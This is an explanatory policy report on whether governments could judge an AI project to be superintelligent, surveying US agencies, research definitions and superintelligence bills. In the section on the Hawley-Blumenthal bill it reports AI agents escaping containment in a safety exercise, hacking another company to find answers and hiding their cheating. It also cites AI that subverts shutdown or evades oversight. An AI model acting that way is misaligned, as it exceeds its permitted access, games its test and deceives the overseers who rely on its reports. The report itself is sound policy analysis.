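# Can a government determine whether an AI training run amounts to superintelligence?

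## What would a government have to decide, and who would decide it?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), one step below it, means AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Researchers dispute the exact definitions of both, but legislators, treaty drafters and defence strategists have made proposals that assume a government could recognise superintelligence, or a project about to produce it, and act on that judgement.

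The most familiar use for such a verdict is enforcing a domestic ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An official enforcing a ban would have to order a company to stop very expensive work, and the company would probably challenge the order in court. Under a treaty, a government that suspected a breach would have to persuade other governments, perhaps without showing them how it knew. A government might also need a verdict to decide whether to act against a rival's project through diplomatic pressure, force or sabotage, which some strategists recommend as a deterrent. No judge would review that decision beforehand, and the people making it might have little time.

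### The life of a model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together determine its output for any given input. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer's computers run through an enormous body of text and other data. The model predicts what comes next, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months for a leading model, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

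Post-training makes that raw model useful. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Much of a modern model's skill at mathematics, programming and long independent work comes from this stage. Developers can also resume training a finished model months later.

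Testing happens during or after training. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Its result depends partly on elicitation, the testers' efforts to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Internal deployment usually comes next, when the developer's own staff use the model in their work, including work on the next model. Release to customers or the public comes last, but a company can keep its best model in house indefinitely, so a government that waits for release before examining a model may never see it.

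A training run is one continuous computation that sets or adjusts a model's parameters, so a finished model usually comes out of several runs. This makes it harder to determine whether a run amounts to superintelligence. For example, a long pre-training run might yield an unremarkable model, and a much shorter post-training run might then bring out abilities nobody had seen in it. An assessor (the government body making the judgement) that examined only the pre-training would clear the project too early.

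Two quantities of computation also matter. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the computation used to run the model afterwards. The same weights can perform much better when the operator pays for longer reasoning on each problem or runs thousands of copies together, so an assessor judging what a model can do also has to consider how much computing its owner can afford to run it on.

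Nearly everything an assessor could observe is an indicator, meaning a fact that makes superintelligence more or less likely without proving it. A data centre's electricity use and a sudden change in whom a company hires are both indicators. Evaluation results are also indicators, but much more direct ones.

### Three questions

Public argument tends to run together three questions:

- Is this model superintelligent now?
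- Will this run produce superintelligence?
- Is this project aimed at superintelligence?

The three questions concern what the model can do now, what the training run will produce and what the developer intends, and the answers can differ for the same company on the same day. Suppose a developer is halfway through pre-training and its chief executive has promised superintelligence for years. The half-trained model is plainly not superintelligent, but the company's purpose is on record. Nobody knows whether the run will produce superintelligence, and the chief executive's promises are weak evidence that it will, since ambitious projects often fail. Conversely, a company that wanted only a better programming assistant might end up with a system that meets every proposed definition of superintelligence.

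Present ability is the easiest of these to test, because there is a model to examine. But if the law forbids building superintelligence, somebody has already broken it by the time an assessor can confirm that the system is superintelligent, and the developer's staff may have been using the system for weeks. The delay is a worse problem for a government thinking of stopping a rival, because its aim is to act before the rival has a working system. In both cases, the government needs a forecast, or a finding about purpose that can stand in for one.

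Courts decide questions of intent every day, from documents and testimony, but they have no comparable practice for deciding what a partly trained network will be able to do in three months. The engineers training it may not know either. This gives legislators a reason to base bans on a developer's purpose. However, such a ban would miss a developer who builds superintelligence without meaning to, and it would cover many who announce the goal and never come near it.

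### Two kinds of assessor

How much an assessor can find out depends first on whether the company is subject to the law of the assessor's own country. A domestic regulator could demand the weights, the training logs and interviews with staff if the legislature gave it the power. With the weights, its testers could run the model on their own problems and train it further to see whether it was hiding ability or only lacked practice. From the logs, they could learn how much computation the developer used, what it was used for, and how performance changed between checkpoints. Staff could explain what the company was trying to do and which results surprised them. Even with all this evidence, the regulator could be wrong, especially about the forecast.

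An intelligence service judging a foreign project has to start from outside it. The service can look at buildings and power lines, trace chip purchases, read what the project's researchers publish, and test any models the project releases. It can also try to intercept messages or recruit someone inside. A well-placed source or a stolen copy of the weights would provide much of the missing information, but no service can count on getting either, and a source can lie. The service also has to allow for deception by people who know it is watching. A company can deceive its regulator too, but the regulator can return the next day with more questions and penalize false answers.

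The United States currently has no regulator with the powers just described. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked authority to make developers submit frontier models (the most capable current ones) for vetting. They recommended a voluntary arrangement using existing agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes mandatory approval, CAISI already evaluates frontier models before deployment, with the developers' consent.

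### What US bodies have been asked to do

No US body has a public mandate to declare that a system is superintelligent. Several have tasks similar enough to be mistaken for this one, and the government's own vocabulary adds to the confusion.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, across federal agencies. Only the name changes. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), SI takes over the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. An email spam filter plausibly qualifies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days,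 until 28 November, to draft a proper definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Until Congress adopts something narrower, "super intelligence" in a federal document means AI in general.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its stated job is to coordinate federal efforts so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the announcement as quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announced purpose does not include testing models or ruling on them. The task force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, and it answers to the president and the White House chief of staff. Its members include the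 chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

Clayton's other office would not supply the missing powers either. A pending intelligence bill would state that the Director of National Intelligence has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill would also limit the legal meaning of "national intelligence" to foreign threats. If it passes, the head of the task force will clearly be an outside observer, with no right to demand a US company's logs.

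The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee comes closer to this question. Congress provided for it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* describes the provision as it stood in the compromise text before the final votes. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, which was to be set up by 1 April 2026. It must propose policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist now, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and study the technologies that might lead to them. It must also examine what adversaries are doing, including any pursuit of AGI.

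That last duty is almost explicitly the purpose question, applied to foreign projects. But the text refers to AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence, and the committee must give Congress a general report by 31 January 2027. A committee of very senior officers with other full-time jobs can reasonably produce a policy paper, but it would be poorly suited to judging a particular training run at short notice.

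That work would fall to the intelligence agencies. In June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies that threaten US security or competitiveness. The order covers the whole field, from chips and data centres to models, applications and government policy. An analyst could write a paper under it on whether a Chinese laboratory was close to superintelligence, but the published text does not call for one and sets no threshold for raising an alarm. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which could contain a more specific instruction.

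Another part of this effort came to light in December. *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that a new CIA unit briefs American AI companies on China's AI strategy, where Chinese work is advancing or struggling, and which US technologies Chinese spies are after. The Post relied on one current and two former officials and could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. If the account is right, the CIA is already assessing how far Chinese developers have got, and any judgement about a foreign project would have to start from work like this. But the unit's reported aim is to help American firms keep their lead, which requires an ongoing comparison of the two countries' industries. That comparison could be accurate without establishing whether either country is near an absolute threshold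 such as superintelligence.

The only arrangement that resembles a verdict is a domestic one, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Several agencies are to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may ask about models still under development, and may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize a licensing requirement.

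The designation is based on a model's skill at attacking and defending computer systems. A model could qualify while being mediocre at everything else, and a system with enormous scientific ability could in principle fall short if its developer had removed its hacking skills. The designation is therefore at best a weak indicator of superintelligence, and how weak is hard to say because so little of the process is public. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, outsiders do not know which kinds of capability trigger designation, what standard of evidence applies or how the NSA Director reaches a decision. In October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the range of models it covers among the unknowns. An earlier article by the same writer, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration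 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes covered models more broadly, as general-purpose systems that match or exceed today's most advanced. The order contains no such definition. Even under that broader description, the standard is relative and rises with each new release, so a model could meet it without being anywhere near superintelligence.

The system also turned out not to be entirely voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy organisation hostile to the administration, concludes that the system amounts to licensing without a statute. That label is debatable, but OpenAI publicly acknowledged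 the request, and the episode shows that the US government can restrict a model quickly. The government acted because of the models' hacking ability, after they had finished training, and nobody had to decide whether they were superintelligent.

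## What do researchers mean by superintelligence?

The federal definition of "super intelligence" covers AI in general, so an assessor can't use it to judge whether a model is superintelligent. Researchers have been proposing narrower definitions since 1965. These all describe a machine that is better than people at most or all kinds of thinking, but they differ on which people, how much better and how many kinds of thinking. In a real case, the answer would depend on those details.

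### Five definitions

The statistician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. But Good's argument depends only on that activity, so a system that designed AI better than any engineer but wrote poor novels could start the same chain of improvement without meeting the definition.

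In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used slightly looser wording, calling a mind superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*). "Virtually all" allows for a few gaps. The definition does not specify whether "humans" means typical adults or the best specialists.

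*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it can do that well). A "Competent" system, at Level 2, matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" system, at Level 3, matches at least the 90th. The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. At Level 5, a system outperforms 100% of humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, which labels a general system at that level "Artificial Superintelligence". A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it can be much worse at the rest.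 The scale rates what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so it suits an assessor who wants an answer before release.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is a campaign document with more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. Its preamble defines the term by describing the leading companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" presumably means each person individually, but it could also mean humanity working together, which would be much harder to outperform.

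*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most demanding definition, a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building AGI or superintelligence, also compares superintelligence with collective human expertise.

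| Definition | Human comparator | Breadth | Margin | Autonomy | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Not mentioned | Not included |
| Bostrom | "Humans", not specified | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | Not mentioned | Not included |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Every individual | Most cognitive tasks, plus the ability to learn new ones | Any lead counts | Graded separately | Not required, but they add to generality |
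| Future of Life Institute | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | Not mentioned | Not included |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably better, about ten times faster | Not specified | Unclear |

Whether a system counts as superintelligent depends most on which humans it is compared with. No single engineer could design an airliner and get it certified, but Boeing and Airbus do it regularly. A system could therefore outperform any individual engineer and still be much less capable than a large manufacturer.

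The AI side can also be a group. Genewein and colleagues note that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances running in parallel, and they set the bar high partly to avoid having to separate individuals from groups. Bostrom called the group version "collective superintelligence", which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* defines as a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A model that falls short of the bar as a single copy might therefore meet it when many copies work together, and in that case a government could not settle the question from the training run alone.

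Genewein and colleagues fixed the technology at 2010 levels because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a limit like this, a research organisation could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. The limit makes the definition coherent, but nobody can run the test. The nearest real comparison would be with what a whole research field achieved in the 2010s, but the training data of a model trained on recent text already includes those results.

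The other dimensions are also imprecise. The definitions don't quantify "far", "greatly" or "significantly", and Genewein and colleagues' factor of ten applies only to speed. No system could outperform humans at literally "all" tasks, because humans can already do some of them perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses. "Virtually all" and "essentially all" avoid this problem, but the assessor must still decide how many exceptions to allow.

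Most of the definitions do not mention autonomy, so a system that acts only when given a task could qualify. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but a government worried about losing control of the system would need to assess separately whether it pursues goals by itself. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) does include autonomy in its measurement, along with physical embodiment and eight other properties.

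Researchers now mostly leave physical tasks out of the discussion. AGI originally meant a machine that could do anything a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Researchers narrowed the term to computer work as robotics fell behind. Genewein and colleagues' phrase "domains of human activity" seems to include plumbing and surgery, but their report leaves out forecasts about robotics, so they probably did not mean to include them.

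### The Legg-Hutter score

Genewein and colleagues can be informal because they can rely on an existing mathematical definition. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses it as a single number. Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses an action. An environment could be a chess game, a maze or a stock market, as long as a computer could in principle simulate it. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so the agent's expected total, written V, lies between 0 and 1. The score adds up V over every possible environment, giving simpler environments more weight:

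Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on reward. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

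This measure separates skill from generality, which is hard to do with the verbal definitions. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has a very high V for chess and a low V nearly everywhere else, so its total is tiny. A simple program that learns a little from experience in any setting would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the maximum score by definition.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. There are infinitely many environments, and no general procedure can find the shortest program for an arbitrary object, because some candidate programs run forever and no general method can tell which ones. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing an agent on a large random sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. Four years later, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence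 Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) still described building a practical test as "not straightforward".

An assessor could not use even a good approximation to decide whether a system is superintelligent, because the scale has no mark for human ability. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score, but suspected they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. The ranking of two agents can also depend on which programming language defines "shortest", although Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many settings, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason to give simple environments more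 weight.

AIXI is a learning algorithm, so Genewein and colleagues say it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method rather than with the trained model. This is a further problem for anyone judging a training run, because a regulator would be examining the trained model.

### Uneven ability

The differences between these definitions matter more because AI ability is jagged: a system can exceed every expert in one field and fail at easy tasks in another. A system that improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, would meet all the definitions in fairly quick succession. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof for the forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and put forward a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, written for the proof checker Lean. They also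 say that current models have clear limitations in planning, very long tasks and learning continually after training. Evaluations can measure some of this unevenness, but a definition has to specify how much of it is acceptable.

Suppose a company trains a model called Osprey, and an assessor divides human cognitive work into 100 kinds of task of equal importance. Osprey is far better than any living specialist at 80 of them. It is far better than a typical professional at another 17, but a few of the world's best people still beat it at these. Most adults easily beat it at the last three, which include reading cluttered diagrams. Osprey learns new skills quickly, works only on goals that people give it and has no body. A very large research organisation given ten years would do better than Osprey on most problems, however many copies the company ran.

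Now suppose that six more weeks of post-training raise the 17 middling skills to the level of the best 80, while nothing else changes.

| Definition | Osprey | Osprey after more training |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No | No, because of three weak skills |
| Bostrom | Yes against typical professionals, no against the best | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | No | Probably yes |
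| Genewein and colleagues | No | No |
| Legg and Hutter | A score, but no verdict | A score, but no verdict |

The assessor in this example knows everything about Osprey, but whether it counts as superintelligence still depends on the definition used, so more testing would not help. The company could deny that it had built superintelligence, and its critics could say that it had, without either making a false claim.

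Choosing one definition would remove most of the disagreement, but the result would still depend on how the assessor divides skills into tasks. If the assessor split Osprey's three weak skills into 30 narrower ones, the retrained model would excel at 97 of 127 kinds of task, or about 76%. The same model would then not excel at "essentially all" tasks, though it would still pass Level 5, which requires only "most".

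A combined score could handle weak spots differently, but the choice of formula has a large effect. Chojecki uses a weighted geometric mean, which gives uneven systems lower scores than an ordinary average would. For example, if ten measures count equally, a system with nine perfect scores and one score of 0.01 has an ordinary average of 0.90 but a geometric mean of only 0.63. A zero on any measure makes the geometric mean zero. Whether that is sensible depends on the weak skill, since poor diagram reading might seriously hinder work in a robotics laboratory without hindering hacking.

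Two categories may be too few to describe a system's breadth. Morris and colleagues classify systems only as "narrow" or "general". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces that division with a graded scale of generality, on which an assessor could at least report that Osprey is very broad with specific gaps.

### Could two assessors agree?

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, offers a way to judge the definitions themselves. The framework, DAF-AGI, covers definitions of AGI, but the method carries over to superintelligence. It treats a definition as a proposed public standard and rates it low, partial or high on five criteria:

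- Operationalizability: could someone turn the definition into a test whose result competent parties would agree on?
- Generality: does it fix a broad set of domains in advance, or require success in unfamiliar conditions?
- Autonomy: does it say whether the system must set its own goals? A clear "no" scores as well as a clear "yes".
- Reference standard: does it specify which humans, or what other benchmark, the system must match?
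- Stability: does the rule keep the same meaning over time, with no changes after the results are in?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. Aguilera Briones does not combine the ratings into a total because that would hide the disagreements.

None of the definitions rates high on all five criteria. The loosest type, which counts a system as AGI if it beats people on some chosen set of tasks, scores low on everything except operationalizability, where its rating is partial. The Levels of AGI scale scores well on generality and autonomy but only partially meets the other three criteria, because it describes what a suitable set of tests would look like without supplying one. Definitions that come with actual tests score best on testability. One compares a system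 with a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability that psychologists already measure. Another, from the AI researcher François Chollet, looks at how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles.

Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to one claim, that AI systems had already reached AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The loose task-based definition could support the claim, but the Levels scale, the psychological battery and the puzzle tests did not. An economic definition could not settle it without evidence of how many workers AI could replace. The Osprey problem therefore also arises with real systems. The data came from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

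Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration alone, and says that independent raters still need to try the method. This is a significant gap because the framework is about whether competent people would agree. The main finding is less affected, because anyone can read the definitions and see that they measure different things.

By the same criteria, the five definitions of superintelligence would probably do worse than the best definitions of AGI. None comes with a fixed set of tests. Good's definition and the Levels scale name a fairly clear comparator, while Bostrom's does not. Genewein and colleagues describe their comparator in the most detail, but it is the hardest to test against. Even an ordinary human baseline is often missing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the Levels paper, says existing tests lack robust comparisons with human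 performance and do not cover the full breadth of human cognition.

The audit would also show that Google DeepMind researchers wrote the Levels scale and most of *From AGI to ASI*, and a regulator might one day apply either one to Google DeepMind's own models. The Future of Life Institute is campaigning for a ban. Aguilera Briones says that having an interest does not make a definition wrong, but it is a good reason for a government to examine a definition before adopting it.

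The right definition also depends on how the government wants to use it. Aguilera Briones designed the criteria for settling public disputes, where a wrong "yes" is a serious mistake, and accepts that a definition meant to trigger early precautions could reasonably allow more false alarms. A government might therefore want a strict definition for ordering a company to shut down a project and a looser one for deciding which projects to watch.

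### Is the idea itself flawed?

Some researchers would stop looking for a better definition. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general. They say evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and people do not notice what they are bad at. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other humans are so poor at it, and ordinary software plays far better. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method is best for every problem, and conclude that a truly general machine is not feasible.

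Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues seem right about human limits, but this counts less against superintelligence than against AGI. Good's machine has to beat people at the things people do, whether or not those things add up to "general" intelligence. The no-free-lunch theorem is also a weaker objection here than it looks, because it treats all possible problems as equally important. The definitions based on human comparison concern only the small share of problems that people work on, and the Legg-Hutter score gives simple problems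 more weight.

Their complaint about testing is harder to answer. They point out that a definition based on performance requires an ever-growing list of tasks, with no obvious place to stop. They would instead measure how fast a system learns new tasks. Their proposed goal is AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also handle tasks that humans can't. One advantage of this approach is that an assessor could time how long a model takes to master an unfamiliar task. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as "important", which is no easier than deciding what counts as "essentially all".

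Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a more practical objection in 2026. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The fuzziness was harmless while AI was far from all of them, but the best systems now satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. As a result, some serious people say that AGI has arrived while others put it a decade or more away. Toner thinks "superintelligence" is just as fuzzy but still distant enough for the term to be useful as a general direction. If a government had to rule on whether a particular model was superintelligent, superintelligence would no longer be distant, and Toner's criticism of AGI would apply fully to it too.

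The usual reply is that a vague boundary can still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but three grains are not a heap and a truckload is. Likewise, Deep Blue fails every definition here, while a system that outperformed entire research fields at nearly everything, in a tenth of the time and with no weak skills, would satisfy all five verbal definitions. This is a good answer to anyone who says the word is meaningless, but it is less useful to an assessor, because a model like Osprey falls between the clear cases. A government that waited for an indisputable case would already have let the developer pass every less demanding threshold.

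Toner suggests naming the specific change one is worried about, such as AI research that runs without human researchers, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. A regulator with access to a company could investigate whether its AI research still depended on its staff. This would not require ranking the model against all of humanity. Finding that the research no longer depended on staff would not prove superintelligence, but it would identify the activity that Good's argument relies on.

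## How do bills and draft treaties define it?

Two US bills and a draft treaty define superintelligence, and governments would have to apply those definitions to real systems. The consequences of a positive finding differ greatly. Under the first bill, officials who thought superintelligence was likely would draw up options for Congress. Under the second, people could go to prison for up to 20 years and a federal agency would supervise the system's destruction. Under the draft treaty, other countries might disrupt the project. A vague definition is tolerable in the first bill but much less so in the second bill or the treaty.

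### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The oldest of the three is S. 2938, published as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It counts AI as artificial superintelligence if it "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals.
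- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adapting.
- It might be able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The strongest public models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's Astra, arguably have the autonomy that the bill describes. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Agents that find their own way out of a test are coping with an open-ended setting, although these agents may not have been running a public model. A sceptic could reply that the models still fall short, since Genewein and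 colleagues list planning and very long tasks among current models' weaknesses. The bill sets no minimum length for a "long" period, so both sides could be right.

The comparison with humans is also open to dispute. When OpenAI released Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* article arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. Today's best models probably do match people at most cognitive tasks if "human" means an ordinary adult, but the claim is much harder to defend if it means a specialist in each field. A developer's lawyers would probably contest the word "learning" first, because current models have trouble learning continually after training.

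This is a low bar for superintelligence, roughly Level 2 on the Levels of AGI scale, where superintelligence is Level 5. The bill's other two characteristics seem intended to compensate for that.

The self-modification test is the hardest to apply because it depends on one possibility within another. The AI must enable software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly" circumvent oversight. A literal reading might cover any model that can write the code to retrain a copy of itself, while a strict reading requires evidence that a model could make itself more capable and escape control by doing so. The OpenAI incident isn't such evidence because, as Axios describes it, the agents broke out of their surroundings without altering themselves. Testers could give a model access to its own training code in a sealed environment and watch what it did, but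 they would still have to judge whether the result posed an unprecedented risk to humanity.

Whether Astra is artificial superintelligence under S. 2938 depends largely on how much weight an official gives the words "potentially" and "plausibly". If the official reads them broadly, Astra qualifies, a result very few researchers would accept.

The bill can work despite this ambiguity because it would set up an evaluation programme rather than ban superintelligence. The programme, in the Department of Energy, would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run of that size, so officials could start asking questions before the model was finished.

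The programme would then help Congress determine the "potential" for AI systems to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", officials would propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation. They would be making a forecast and updating it every year while the programme lasts, which is seven years unless Congress renews it. They could do all of this without ruling that a particular model had met the definition.

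### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

These words widen the definition considerably, because the assessor has to judge both the model and everything that somebody could easily turn it into. Without them, a developer could leave out a component, such as long-term memory or the software that lets a model work unsupervised, and add it after the inspectors had gone.

A programmer can connect a model to new tools in an afternoon. Someone with the weights can often train away its refusals cheaply in a few days. Further post-training to add new skills might take weeks and a lot of money. Running more copies, or letting each one reason for longer, can also improve results, but it doesn't change the weights and may not count as modification.

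The bill doesn't define "easily", and how easy a modification is depends on who makes it. Osprey, the imaginary model from the previous section, needed six more weeks of post-training to meet the Future of Life Institute's definition. Its developer, which already had the staff and chips, might consider that easy, while a university with a copy of the weights might find it impossible. If the developer's resources set the standard, a definition that combined the institute's test with this clause would have covered Osprey six weeks earlier.

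American gun law uses a comparable phrase, counting a weapon as a machine gun if someone can "readily" restore it to automatic fire. Courts applying it have considered the time, skill, equipment and money required. An assessor could use the same factors for AI, but the effect of more training on a model is often unclear until somebody has done it, while a gunsmith knows in advance that a certain part will make a rifle fire automatically.

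The assessor would therefore have to try. If the attempt failed, the developer's engineers might still succeed, since they know the model better. If the attempt succeeded, the assessor would have built the system that the law was meant to prevent. Under a ban on development, government testers would need an explicit exemption and a very secure place to work. An intelligence service without the weights could not try, and would have to guess from what it knew of similar models.

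### The Sanders-Casar ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their planned bill, reuses much of the Hawley-Blumenthal wording but drops the requirements for autonomy and self-modification. The ban would cover any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The summary also adds a second way to qualify, which covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

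That wording would have banned AGI. Brockman made his remark about Astra on 3 September, the day the sponsors announced the bill. Under the summary's definition, he would have come close to admitting that OpenAI had just released an illegal product.

The sponsors also described the ban in other ways that day. In a post quoted by Axios, Sanders described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human" that could act on its own, outside human control. This definition is much harder to meet and again includes autonomy. The press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", which a fairly weak model might have.

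The full text appeared later in September, when the sponsors introduced the bill. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill now covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026) also reports, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the system must exceed human ability.

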